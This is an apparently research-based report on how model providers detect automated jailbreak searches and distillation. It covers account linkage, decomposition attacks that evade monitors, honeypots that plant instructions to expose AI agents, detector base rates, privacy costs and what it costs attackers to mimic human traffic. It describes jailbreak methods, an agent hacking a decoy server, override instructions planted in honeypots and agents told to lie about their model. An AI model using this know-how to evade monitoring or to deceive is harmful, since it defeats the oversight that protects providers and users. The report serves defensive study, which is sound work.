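The trade in logs makes it unclear what counts as a distillation campaign. Suppose a student uses the reseller to ask Claude for help with an essay, and the reseller later sells the conversation, which becomes training data for a competitor. A person wrote the prompt for an ordinary purpose, and nothing in it could reveal the sale that followed. Anthropic doesn't say whether its 16 million exchanges include conversations like this, or whether the reseller's 20,000 accounts are among the 24,000 it reports.

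A resold account may not fit either label, human or automated, because a relay program sends every request, but several people may have written some of them and a script the rest. The combined traffic can run day and night, switch between languages and include many simultaneous conversations. These patterns would suggest automation in one person's account, but here they may come entirely from people typing. A script can also be missed because its prompts are less conspicuous among human conversations. Judging each conversation separately avoids some of this confusion, but short attacks then leave little evidence.

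People who jailbreak models also buy resold access. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a forum user who sold a hacking tool built on jailbroken Claude models and claimed to have bought the access key from a Telegram reseller for $4. The registration and payment details behind such a key belong to whoever opened the account. A provider that uses these details to link the account to others may therefore find the reseller and many customers who never tried a jailbreak.

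### From copying to jailbreak searches

Accounts can be linked through payment, networks and timing in jailbreak searches as well as in distillation, because these links don't depend on the content of the prompts. A provider answers most distillation prompts, since each one looks like ordinary work, whereas a live jailbreak search triggers refusals and flags.

Those flags make linkage easier by reducing the number of accounts to compare. If 1,000 of a provider's million accounts have recent flags, they form about 500,000 pairs instead of 500 billion. Among those pairs, a detail that two unrelated accounts share one time in a million would produce half a false match on average. This estimate is too low for prompt structure, because unrelated people who copy jailbreaks from the same website get flagged for the same text. It is more reasonable for payment cards.

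In other respects, a jailbreak search is harder to link across accounts than a distillation campaign. Distillation requires many answers, and the campaigns that Anthropic describes lasted long enough for investigators to study them. PAIR sends at most 90 prompts per harmful request, which a handful of accounts could send, and a search can stop at its first success. The attacker can then use the jailbreak from an account that took no part in the search.

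A provider can sometimes block a search without linking any accounts, by using monitors that group prompts by meaning. These monitors work best when few innocent people ask for anything similar.

### The limit when accounts can't be linked

Some attacks consist of requests that innocent people often make. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies harmful tasks that an attacker can complete by combining the answers to several acceptable requests, much as GTG-1002's software did. It examines how well a provider could defend itself if the attacker's accounts had no detectable connection.

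When three accounts each ask for one piece of such a task, they may belong to three strangers or to one person who will combine the answers. The provider's log is the same in both cases, so any rule based on it leads to the same decisions. A better language model doesn't solve the problem, because its only input is that same log.

The mathematical analysis gives the provider every other advantage. It has the complete history of requests, knows exactly what each one contributes to a harmful task, and makes no errors about the accounts it can link. If the attacker makes one attempt, and nothing visible distinguishes the attacker's requests from innocent ones, the lowest success rate the provider can force on the attacker is:

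attack success = max(0, 1 − B/D)

B is the number of innocent requests the provider is willing to block, and D is the number it would have to block to stop every attack. Setting B to half of D therefore halves the attacker's success.

Sun and colleagues built 91 hacking-related programming tasks that language models refuse when asked directly. The attacker needs 365 acceptable requests to complete them all. The researchers matched these with 11,393 innocent requests for the same functions. A provider that wanted to stop every attack would have to deny 1,998 of the innocent requests (D), or 17.5%.

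Account history can greatly reduce the share of innocent requests a provider has to deny. If innocent requests come from established accounts and the attacker's come from new ones, the provider can single out newcomers who ask for a necessary piece. It could then stop every attack while denying only about 0.8% of the matched innocent requests. When innocent users also arrived through new accounts, the share denied returned to 17.5%.

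### Why retries matter

The defence that needs few refusals works only when everyone tries once. Suppose the provider may refuse at most 1% of innocent requests. If innocent users give up after one refusal, it can turn away 1% of them, more than the 0.8% the defence needs. If they try 16 times, each user it turns away accounts for 16 refusals, so it reaches the 1% cap after turning away about one user in 1,600. The provider can then use the defence only about 8% of the time, and 92% of attacks succeed. With two attempts, 37% succeed.

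This calculation depends on how the provider counts wrongful denials. Sun and colleagues find that retries leave the trade-off unchanged if the provider counts only the users it never serves, however often they try. This way of counting is defensible, but it requires the provider to refuse the same innocent people every time they return.

Retries also show an attacker which requests pass, so the attacker can adapt, while the provider doesn't learn whether a refusal stopped an attack or an innocent user. In simulations, an attacker who learned only from which requests passed reached a median success rate of 99.4%, compared with 47.2% for one who never changed approach.

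Ten policies, including one with no defence, did no better in practice. Sun and colleagues capped wrongful denials at 1% for the matched innocent requests and 0.5% for unrelated traffic. On the main test tasks, the best policy within both caps let 97.6% of attacks succeed at the first attempt. An adaptation of Brown and colleagues' clustering monitor stopped none. On task types absent from the defences' training, and with innocent matches at their most plentiful, every policy within the caps let at least 99% of attacks succeed at the first attempt and all of them by the second.

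One of the ten policies had exact information about what each request provided. It stopped every attack when it pooled requests from all accounts, but it also denied 22% of the matched innocent requests. With a separate tally for each account, it denied no innocent requests but stopped no attacks, because the attacker used new accounts. A hypothetical monitor with information about who would combine the answers stopped every attack and denied nobody else. Linking accounts better would therefore have helped more than interpreting the prompts better.

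The test is severe because the researchers used language models to generate the innocent requests as variations on the attacker's, and there is no public data on how often real customers send requests that match so closely. When matches were scarce, one policy within the caps held the attacker to 40% at the first attempt, though this rose to 84% by the fifth. The result also matters less for an ordinary jailbreak search, because few innocent people send anything like a hundred rewordings of a request for a weapon. A provider can therefore block the whole group of requests without knowing who sent them.

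Sun and colleagues conclude that a provider must either have evidence from outside the requests, such as reliable identity checks or payment records, or make new accounts and repeated attempts expensive. Another company's records might also help link the accounts. The joint advisory urges model developers, cloud platforms and resellers to compare suspicious activity, but SecureWorld points out that competing laboratories have no established system for doing so and that the advisory doesn't say who should run one.

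Identity checks can fail even when the identity is real. In the grey market that Uren describes, suppliers offer foreign phone numbers and forged documents. If those don't work, agents travel to low-income countries and recruit people to complete the checks in person. The provider then has a verified name for the account, but the person with that name may never send a prompt.

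## Can a provider test whether a person or a program is reading the replies?

An identity check shows who opened an account, but not who or what reads the replies. To find out, a provider could put something into a reply that a person, a language model and a simple script would each handle differently. Most research on such tests comes from honeypots, decoy servers that their owners leave open to attack in order to study the attackers.

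### A test in two parts

A defender can test for a language model by hiding a plain-English instruction in the output and timing the response. A simple script ignores the instruction because it sends a fixed series of commands and searches the output for patterns. A person may follow the instruction but needs time to read and type. A language model may also follow it, and only a language model should do so almost at once.

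Reworr and Volkov (2025) built a test of this kind at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, and describe it in *LLM Agent Honeypot*. Their honeypot imitated a server that accepts remote logins. They planted instructions in its welcome message, the output of common commands and some files. If a visitor obeyed, they used a further message to try to make it reveal its operator's instructions.

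They first tried this on their own hacking agents, built on GPT-4o. A blunt order to ignore earlier instructions worked 82% of the time on one type of agent and 6% on another. An instruction presented as an important message worked every time on both. Attempts to extract the operator's instructions succeeded 40% of the time.

Palisade Research classed an attacker on its honeypot as a potential AI agent if it followed a planted instruction, and as a confirmed agent if it also responded quickly enough. In about three months on the public internet, the honeypot recorded 8,130,731 hacking attempts, including eight by potential agents. The project's dashboard, *LLM Agent Honeypot*, later showed 16,629,593 attempts, 14 potential agents and three confirmed ones, with data running into December 2025.

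These figures are a poor guide to how many AI agents were attacking servers. The dashboard lists seven network addresses for the 14 detections, and ten of the detections came from three of them, so there may have been fewer than 14 attackers. But the honeypot would have missed any agent that read the instruction and ignored it.

### How fast is too fast for a person?

Reworr and Volkov set their threshold at 1.7 seconds, although some descriptions of the project give 1.5 seconds. They based it on 173 responses from their own GPT-4o agents, which took 1.2 seconds on average. They say people need several seconds, but they published no measurements of people. Ordinary bots were faster than the agents, averaging 0.67 seconds over 13,638 responses. Speed can therefore help rule out a person, but the planted instruction is needed to tell a language model from a script.

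One session that passed both parts of the test did so narrowly. Its 37 responses had a mean time of 1.63 seconds and a median of 1.72, so it would have failed with a threshold of 1.5 seconds. Only one of the 37 responses was to a planted instruction.

In another session, the visitor followed planted instructions but took 5.9 seconds on average between commands, and often more than ten seconds. Reworr and Volkov think this was probably a person who happened to comply, though they couldn't rule out a slow agent.

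A recent case makes the slow agent more plausible. *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (Boero, 2026) reports that Amazon Web Services (AWS) observed an AI agent attacking one of its decoys for 12.7 minutes, with no typing errors and almost no human help. AWS counted 94 actions, according to *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026). That averages one every eight seconds, which is slower than the session that Reworr and Volkov attributed to a person. Yet after reading a list of tools, the agent took only 348 milliseconds to pick out the one that returned credentials. If AWS identified the visitor correctly, the delay after a particular piece of text is more informative than the average for a session.

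A quick reaction can also come from a simple script. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes decoy servers that offered fake access credentials. An attacker's script collected 53 sets and tried each one on an Amazon AI service within ten seconds of stealing it. The script also identified itself as well-known AI crawlers, including ClaudeBot and GPTBot. Neither its speed nor those names meant that a language model was making the decisions.

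### Traps that don't give orders

Newer agents are better at spotting planted instructions. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) adapted a published instruction to ask agents for the name of their model, then planted it on a decoy server. In 30 runs with five recent models, no agent gave its model's real name. The researchers could fairly assess the agent's reaction in 21 of those runs. In all 21, the agent recognised the text as an attempt to manipulate it, and in 12 it also called the server a trap.

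The agents still sent 27 messages to the address in the instruction, with false names or no name. A script that couldn't read the instruction would have been unlikely to do that. Planted text may therefore reveal that a language model is present, even when it doesn't reveal which one, but it can also alert the attacker.

Pasquini and colleagues instead offer something the attacker wants in exchange for useful information. One of their decoys appears to hold credentials for electricity substations. To get them, a visitor has to name the model it runs on and write several short work records, such as a risk assessment. Nothing in the exchange tells the agent to abandon its task. In a direct comparison, this approach obtained the model's real name in 14 of 15 runs.

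A good trap asks for something that different models answer differently. Pasquini and colleagues define this with the total variation distance, which compares the probabilities P and Q that two models give to each possible answer x:

TV(P, Q) = ½ · Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

Suppose a form asks for an employee's name. One model enters "Sarah" 80% of the time and "James" 20%, while another enters "Sarah" 30% of the time and "James" 70%. The distance between the models is ½ × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. If both models are equally likely to visit, the best guess from one answer is right 75% of the time. It would be right half the time at a distance of 0 and every time at a distance of 1. The researchers couldn't calculate this distance for real traps, so they had AI agents attack each design and revised it based on how well the results separated the models.

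### How well the traps identify a model

The agents often gave several names. They named a model more than once in 80% of runs and gave at least one false name in 32%, often that of a retired model. The first name was correct in 76% of runs. Discarding known false names and using the first one left raised this to 89%.

The second source of evidence is writing style. A classifier breaks the agent's text into sequences of two to five characters and compares their frequencies with samples from each known model. It picked the right model out of 15 in 45% of runs on one trap and 54% on another, compared with about 7% for random guessing. Using the declared name when there was a valid one, and style otherwise, gave an accuracy of 90% to 92%. The result held when the agent's type of task or software was missing from the classifier's training data.

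Pasquini and colleagues also tried to identify the harness, the software that runs a model's tools and passes the results back to it. Some harnesses hide part of a password before the model sees it, so an agent that tries to log in with the shortened version reveals its harness. Harnesses also differ in how long they let a command run and whether they run several at once. A trap that tested these behaviors correctly identified which of four harnesses was in use in 92% of runs. Three of the six failures were sessions of only four to six requests.

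An operator can tell an agent to lie about which model it uses. In a test with six models, agents given this instruction gave the false name in 92% of runs, and the accuracy of declared names fell from 95% to 8%. The accuracy of identifying models by their style fell only from 81% to 77%, although the classifier had already seen all six models work on the same trap.

Every attacker in these experiments was an AI agent, which is the biggest limitation for telling people from programs. The style classifier always chooses the closest known model, so it would attribute a person's text to a model. The 90% accuracy therefore measures how well the traps distinguish between models when the defender already knows that the attacker is one.

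*Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) did include a human comparison, though a very small one. It tested a decoy password containing special characters that people and language models were meant to copy differently. The form in which the password was later used would then show which of them had copied it. Some of the characters worked consistently on all four 2024 models tested. The human results came from copying the password out of one text editor, and other software might handle the characters differently.

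Ayzenshteyn and colleagues also found that their decoys were generally less effective when phrased as direct orders to the model, often because the model detected the manipulation. That fits the results of *Say Shibboleth*. However, *Optional Traps* (2026) points out that few studies compare AI agents' behaviour on a system with decoys and on an equally well-protected system without them.

### What changes for a model provider

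A honeypot has no legitimate users, so any visit is suspicious. But a model provider sends most of its replies to ordinary customers, many of whom also use programs to read them.

| Who sends the prompts | What reads the replies | Likely effect of a planted instruction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PAIR, or a reasoning model attacking by itself | An attacker model | It may follow the instruction or recognise the test |
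| A fuzzer that checks only for a refusal | A simple check | None |
| Boundary Point Jailbreaking | A program that records only whether the classifier flagged the query | None |
| A person probing by hand | The person | Slow compliance, or suspicion |
| A programmer's coding agent | A language model | It may follow the instruction |
| A shop's help desk | The shop's customers | Confusion |

Attacker models are the most promising target for such a test because they read the replies. But a coding agent reads replies too, so it would produce the same positive result. So would a person who chooses every prompt by hand but asks a chatbot to translate each reply. At best, the test shows that a model is reading the replies, which is useful when the provider already has other evidence of an attack.

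A negative result is even less informative, because the sender could be a person, a cautious attacker model or a fuzzer that checks only whether the model refused. The provider would have to recognise the fuzzer, the most obviously automated of the three, from its sequence of prompts instead.

When a request is ambiguous, the provider's model can ask what the user means, which might be a gentler version of the test. A person or an attacker model will probably answer the question, while a fuzzer will ignore it and send its next variant. The response also gives the provider more text to analyse and another delay to compare with human reading time. None of the honeypot studies tested this on jailbreak searches, and too many questions would annoy customers.

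### The harm to innocent readers

Planted text can do damage outside a honeypot. A coding agent that obeys a hidden instruction may change a customer's files or send data somewhere unexpected. The provider would in effect be attacking its own customer with a prompt injection. Special characters are also risky, because a password or line of code that a customer copies from a reply may not work. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues set a similar limit on their own decoys, which must not break a system or confuse its legitimate users.

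Some defenders reduce the risk by deceiving only visitors they already suspect. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) describes AI Labyrinth, a system from the web security company Cloudflare that sends suspected bots to machine-written decoy pages. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026), a router moves confirmed attackers to an isolated copy of the application. Both systems depend on an earlier detector being right, so they can't replace it.

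*HoneyTrap* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that counters multi-turn jailbreaks by misleading the attacker within the chat itself. Misleading a legitimate user by mistake could be worse than wrongly refusing to answer. If a nurse reworded a question about a drug overdose several times, the system might mistake the nurse for an attacker. The nurse would notice a refusal and could look elsewhere, but might act on a plausible false answer.

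Planted text can also stop an attacker model without identifying it. *Prompt Injections for Defense* (Schneier, 2026) describes how the security company Tracebit placed text on forbidden subjects next to stored passwords. Hacking agents that read the text often refused to continue. Schneier notes that this works only on models with safeguards, and an attacker can choose a model without them. The same text in a provider's replies could stop a customer's agent in the middle of legitimate work.

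### CAPTCHAs and programmatic access

Websites often test for a person with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle designed to be easy for people and hard for programs, such as reading distorted letters or picking out photographs of a bus. Current AI models can read text and recognise objects in images, and agents can operate a web browser, so a correct answer is now weak evidence of a person. How often agents succeed still varies with the puzzle and the agent, and any measured pass rate soon goes out of date. Harder puzzles aren't much of a solution, because they also stop more people, especially those with poor eyesight.

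Many websites also check the browser and its network traffic for signs of automation, which doesn't require a puzzle. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* studies these signs by having AI agents visit test websites and recording details of their browsers and connections. A provider could collect similar data on its own chat page, where prompts arrive through a browser.

Even a reliable CAPTCHA shows only that a person was there to solve it. An attacker can solve one by hand and then start a script, and Crucible's logs contained many mixtures of manual and automated work. Repeating the check during a long session would make this harder but would also interrupt everyone else.

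CAPTCHAs don't suit programmatic access. When a company connects its software to a model, there may be nobody at a screen to solve a puzzle, so a check would stop legitimate work, such as overnight invoice processing, as well as attacks. The provider can require a check when a developer creates an access key, but the key then goes into a program designed to run unattended.

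## How often is automated traffic innocent, and how often would a detector be wrong?

Attack pipelines are probably a tiny part of the automated traffic that model providers receive. Most of the rest comes from businesses, researchers and people whose software sends requests for them, and much of it has the regular timing, high volume or repeated wording of an attack. When real attacks are rare, even a detector with a small error rate can flag far more innocent users than attackers.

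### Innocent programs

Companies' software sends requests to a hosted model through an application programming interface (API). Companies use this to run help desks, sort invoices overnight and translate their web pages. *BurstGPT* (2024), an early study of model traffic, found that API requests arrived in dense, irregular bursts, while chat traffic rose in working hours and fell at night.

Agents have since added much automated traffic. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure*, analysed two weeks of requests to a large commercial platform where agents do coding, data analysis and office work. Of 1.42 million tasks, 35.8% started automatically. These tasks ran at all hours, and many repeated. Of the repeating tasks, 88% belonged to groups that typically ran at least once every half hour. A monitor that looks for night-time activity and steady repetition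 would pick up a lot of scheduled office work.

Work that a person starts can look just as mechanical. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected 4,265 sessions from 43 developers who used Claude Code or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in their daily work. An average session contained 8.9 model calls that followed a message from the developer and 73.6 that followed a tool result. In the busiest 1% of sessions, the agent made more than 1,100 calls after tool results. That exceeds the 1,000 requests above which Mulla and colleagues labelled a hacking session automated, although their method would split a session at every pause longer than five minutes.

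Repeated wording is also normal in innocent traffic. *SMetric* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied two groups of servers that run a commercial coding product at Alibaba, where agents sent most of the requests. Agents built on the same software open every session with the same template, so unrelated customers send identical text. A provider can learn to ignore the templates of popular agents, but a small company's own template may look like a fuzzer's.

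Other innocent programs send real jailbreaks. Companies test their products with tools such as Microsoft's PyRIT and garak, an open-source scanner, which send many attack prompts to a model and score the replies. Academic safety studies run the same searches for jailbreaks that criminals might. Benchmark runs, which ask a model a fixed set of questions to measure its abilities, can resemble distillation, and a benchmark of harmful requests can trigger a refusal or a flag on nearly every prompt.

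There are no good public figures for how widely companies use these testing tools. Mulla and colleagues mention PyRIT but don't report how many Crucible users ran it. Download counts wouldn't show this reliably either, because a single company's test server may download the same tool every night.

### Measuring the automated share

Estimates of the automated share differ enormously, mainly because researchers count different things.

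| Traffic | What counts as automated | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks on the platform that Zheng and colleagues studied | The task started without a user's request | 35.8% |
| Sessions of GitHub Copilot's cloud agent | A failed test run or an alert started the session | 2.2% |
| Model calls in the *TraceLab* sessions | The call followed a tool result | 89% |
| Business use of Claude through the API, 2025 | The customer delegated the task | 77% |
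| Conversations on Claude.ai, November 2025 | The user delegated the task | 45% |

The figure for GitHub comes from *AgentLogs* (2026), a collection of records from Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant. Comments, prompts and assigned tasks started about 87% of its sessions. Another 10.8% came through the API, chat or a connected service such as Slack, and either a person or a program could have started them.

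The 77% figure, which Anthropic published in September 2025, measures how far customers handed a task over to Claude instead of working on it together. It is not the share of traffic that programs send, since software sends all API traffic. Anthropic applied the same distinction to Claude.ai, where a person can delegate a task by typing one sentence. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that the automated share of API use had fallen sharply by February 2026, and attributes the fall to a change in how workflows were classified.

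These figures show that automation is too common to be suspicious by itself, particularly on services built for agents. They don't include the share of a provider's accounts that run programs, which a detector's designer would need.

### People who look like scripts

Some people also behave like programs. A user who dislikes an answer may press "regenerate" ten times within a minute or two, which sends the same prompt each time. Someone who works through a spreadsheet by hand may paste the same instructions above each row.

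A school class can produce several of these signs together. If 30 students paste in the same homework question and each asks twice for a clearer answer, they send 90 prompts on one topic, the most that PAIR sends per request. The prompts might all come from one network address, and the students' accounts would have similar creation dates if their teacher had asked them to sign up that morning.

Strangers can also seem coordinated when an outside event leads them all to ask about the same thing. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) found that tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. A monitor that treats a sudden rise in similar prompts as suspicious has to account for dates like this.

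### Writers in a second language

Detectors of machine-written text can also mistake human writing for a machine's. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (Liang, 2025) describes an experiment, first published in 2023, that tested seven detectors on 91 essays for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays as machine-written, but they classified almost all the American essays correctly. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector and 18 by all seven. These 18 had unusually low perplexity, meaning that a language model could easily predict their wording, possibly because the writers had a limited range of English expressions.

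*Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) tested a newer commercial detector on the same essays. The detector wrongly flagged 23.1% of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones. That is a large improvement, but still a serious error rate for anyone accused. The detector's scores had almost no correlation with perplexity, so something else about the TOEFL essays must have caused the errors.

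In Czech, Al Ali and colleagues found no consistent bias. The commercial detector flagged 2% of essays by foreign learners and 1% of those by native-speaking pupils, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Limited vocabulary makes a text more predictable, while grammatical mistakes make it less so. The mistakes had the larger effect in Czech, which has complicated word endings.

The English comparison is weakened by differences between the two groups in age and writing task. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) avoided this problem by comparing 135,389 mostly academic documents by non-native writers before and after a native-speaking editor corrected them. On the unedited documents from before ChatGPT, the false positive rates of 13 detectors ranged from 0% to 100%.

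Editing lowered some of these rates (one detector's fell from 16.7% to 7.6%) and raised others (another's rose from 25.2% to 31.6%). The author and content stayed the same, so the detectors must have been responding partly to style. But the study has no documents by native writers, so it can't measure bias against non-native ones. A rate of 0% also doesn't prove that a detector is good, because a detector that flags nothing would have the same rate.

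These studies used texts of several hundred words or more, while an ordinary chat message averages about 21 words. A provider would have to test its detector on its own customers' prompts, in each language they use. It would also have to test its detectors in combination, because a perplexity filter flags text that is too unpredictable, while some detectors of machine-written text flag text that is too predictable. Using both could wrongly flag some second-language writers for making mistakes and others for writing simply.

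### Base rates

The share of accusations that are right depends on the detector's accuracy and on how rare attackers are. If b is the base rate, t the share of attackers that the detector catches and f its false positive rate, then:

share of accusations that are right = t·b / (t·b + f·(1 − b))

Suppose a provider has a million accounts and 1 in 10,000 runs an attack pipeline. A detector that catches 95% of these 100 accounts flags 95 of them. If its false positive rate is 1%, it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 innocent accounts. Only 95 of the 10,094 flagged accounts, or about 1 in 106, run attack pipelines.

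Only the providers could know the true base rate, and the 1 in 10,000 used here is an illustration. If attackers were ten times as common, about 9% of accusations would be correct.

Requiring two independent signals of the same quality would make accusations much more accurate. About 90 attackers would trigger both, as would about 100 innocent accounts (1% of the 9,999 that one signal would wrongly accuse), so 47% of accusations would be right.

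Real signals are rarely independent, because one innocent cause can trigger several. A coding agent sends many requests, responds quickly and works through the night. If its owner works in computer security, the content of its prompts may raise flags too. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes using a system that groups and summarises conversations to look for mistakes by Anthropic's safety classifiers. The classifiers had wrongly flagged security-related programming questions, requests for help with CVs, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters.

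The table shows how quickly a second signal stops helping when innocent accounts that trigger one signal are also likely to trigger the other.

| Evidence required | Attackers accused | Innocent accounts accused | Accusations that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One signal | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Two independent signals | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| Two signals, where the second repeats 10% of the first one's false alarms | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
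| Two signals, where the second repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 90 | 5,000 | 1.8% |

A second measure of speed will therefore add little to the first. Evidence from a different part of the record, such as a shared payment card and a long series of edits to one harmful request, should add more, because fewer innocent causes produce both.

A false positive rate of 1% per account may also be too low. The monitor that Brown and colleagues built refused at least 1.47% of innocent conversations, and active users have many conversations. If errors occurred independently at that rate, someone with 100 innocent conversations would have a 77% chance of at least one wrongful refusal. In practice, the same people, such as security programmers, would probably be refused repeatedly, so fewer users would be affected. A provider that bans accounts after a single flag would wrongly ban far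 more users than the error rate per conversation suggests.

### A misleading base rate

If the Crucible study's figure of 4.38% for automated sessions were usable as the base rate in the formula, 81% of the detector's accusations would be right instead of 0.9%.

But everyone in the study was there to attack a model, and the site made automation easy. The figure is the share of attacks that were automated, while a provider needs the share of its accounts that run automated attacks. A dataset with no ordinary customers can't provide that. The share of attacks that are automated may also be different elsewhere, since people who enter a hacking contest are probably better than most at writing scripts.

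### What the label "automated" adds

Even a detector that recognised automation perfectly would be a poor guide to harmful purpose. Suppose 20% of innocent accounts and all 100 attack pipelines are automated. Knowing that an account is automated would raise the chance that it is attacking from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 2,000. Among API accounts, which all run software, this knowledge wouldn't change the chance.

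Labeling accounts as automated is more useful when the provider has already flagged them for their content. For example, 1,000 accounts might each have drawn repeated flags for requests about weapons, with 50 of them running attack pipelines. If 20% of the other 950 are also automated, a perfect detector of automation would narrow the group to 240 accounts and raise the share of attack pipelines from 5% to 21%. The gain would be smaller if many of the other 950 were running safety benchmarks.

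That calculation helps detect attack pipelines, which is different from detecting people who intend harm. A company's nightly security test might send 10,000 jailbreaks through a pipeline, while a person who types ten prompts may be trying to hurt somebody. When content has also been flagged, automation is good evidence of a systematic search and a reason to review the account sooner, because the search could soon succeed. To judge the purpose of the search, the provider needs other evidence, such as an agreement with a red team or what the account does after a jailbreak works.

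Coordination between accounts can matter even when no prompt is harmful. Tamkin and colleagues describe a network of automated accounts that asked Claude for search-engine keywords on one topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the coordinated use did, so Anthropic removed the accounts. Knowing that one of those accounts was automated would have been much less informative than knowing that they were connected.

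### The privacy cost

To find such connections, a provider has to keep and compare its users' activity, but some signals need much less personal information than others. Timing and volume, for example, can be measured without keeping any text. The public *TraceLab* dataset leaves out the developers' messages but includes their lengths, the times and made-up user names.

A provider can find exact copies by storing hashes, which are short codes computed from a text that don't reveal its wording directly. Wang and colleagues used them to measure how much text different requests shared. Changing one letter changes the hash completely, so hashes can't match reworded prompts. Brown and colleagues' monitor can, but it stores the suspicious requests themselves, so a language model may reread an innocent person's awkward question whenever someone else asks something similar.

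With Clio, people see less of this text. A language model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details. The system then groups similar summaries, discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, and describes the rest. Another check removes descriptions that contain private information. Tamkin and colleagues audited 5,000 conversations and found no private data in the final descriptions.

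When Anthropic uses Clio for safety investigations, it switches off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, which would otherwise hide a search run from a single account. It can also link the results to individual accounts. Only a small number of authorised staff can see the results, and a person investigates before Anthropic acts on them. Anthropic leaves out organisations whose data it has agreed not to retain.

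Clio's privacy protections therefore depend on what it is used for. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* promises that employees get no access to raw conversations, but in safety investigations authorised staff can read flagged conversations. The more private version can still help with detection by showing which innocent topics a classifier keeps flagging, since investigators don't need to know who asked about them.

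Group summaries may not be fully private either. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) recovered medical details from up to 65% of invented patient conversations in a local copy of Clio. Anthropic acknowledged the general risk and said it was exploring protections.

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (August 2026) described a trial in which three outside research groups used the system, now called Anthropic Insights, and saw only categories and percentages. Imperial College London audited the data's privacy, and its testers couldn't identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit assumed too weak an attacker. When such studies find violations of Anthropic's rules, the company passes the grouped data to its Safeguards team, so research on ordinary use can also lead to a safety investigation.

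Deleting prompts sooner would protect users better but would limit what a stateful monitor can find. If a provider keeps prompts for 30 days, the monitor can compare at most 30 prompts from an attacker who sends one a day.

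## What does it cost an attacker to make a script look human?

An attacker who sends one prompt a day gives a monitor very little to compare, but also makes very little progress. When Sabolić and colleagues tested Boundary Point Jailbreaking, they allowed it up to 250,000 queries for each harmful request. A single account sending one query a day would need almost 700 years to send that many. Mimicry, which means making automated traffic resemble that of ordinary people, takes much more time and effort for some signals than for others.

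### Wording

Wording is the cheapest signal to disguise. A language model can write fluent prompts for almost no money, and fluent prompts usually get past a perplexity filter.

Passing for a real user is harder, because simulated users still differ from real ones in length, tone and the way they give details. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, had a small language model rewrite maths problems in the style of real messages to a chatbot. Given one rewrite and one real message, a classifier could tell which was which 97% to 98% of the time. Only 7.9% of the rewrites passed as user-like, so an attacker would have to generate about 13 to get one that passed. Generating 13 short texts costs very little, and a larger model would probably need fewer attempts.

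Better wording doesn't disguise the request itself, which a safety classifier may still flag.

### Timing

Imitating human timing slows an attack down. A single account sending one query every two seconds would finish 250,000 queries in about 5.8 days, but nobody types at that pace day and night. At 100 prompts a day, which is heavy use but possible for a person, the search would take 2,500 days, or nearly seven years. The provider would almost certainly have replaced the model by then.

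The table applies the same pace of 100 prompts per account per day to attacks described earlier.

| Attack | Queries | One account | Ten accounts | Queries per account in a network of 20,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PAIR, one harmful request | Up to 90 | Under a day | Under a day | Fewer than 1 |
| Best-of-N, one harmful request | Up to 10,000 | 100 days | 10 days | Fewer than 1 |
| Boundary Point Jailbreaking, capped at 250,000 | 250,000 | 6.8 years | 250 days | 12.5 |
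| Boundary Point Jailbreaking against Anthropic's classifiers | 660,000 | 18 years | 1.8 years | 33 |

A network of 20,000 accounts is realistic, since Anthropic counted about 24,000 in the campaigns it disclosed in February. For a network that large, imitating human timing adds almost nothing to what the attacker pays for the accounts. If a program sends one query every two seconds and takes the accounts in turn, each account sends a prompt about every 11 hours, or two or three a day, and the search still finishes in 5.8 days.

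### The price of accounts

Opening an account often requires a phone number that can receive a confirmation code, and sellers will receive that code on a buyer's behalf for a fee. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reports that in the year to July 2025 the fee averaged $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and buyers face photo ID rules. The Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index's *Methodology* lists OpenAI among the platforms it covers and gives a typical price of about 50 cents. Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the study, called the costs "absolutely trivial" in The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025).

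At the US price, 20,000 confirmations cost $5,200. But a confirmation may not produce a working account. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large seller and over 90% with another. If an attacker also had to pay for the failures, 20,000 accounts would cost about $25,000 at the lower success rate.

Sharing phone numbers can reduce the bill. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Amortization*, compare two ways of opening g accounts when each number costs K, can verify m accounts, and leaves a further cost of c for every account:

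cost with separate numbers = g · (K + c)

cost with shared numbers = K · ⌈g/m⌉ + g · c

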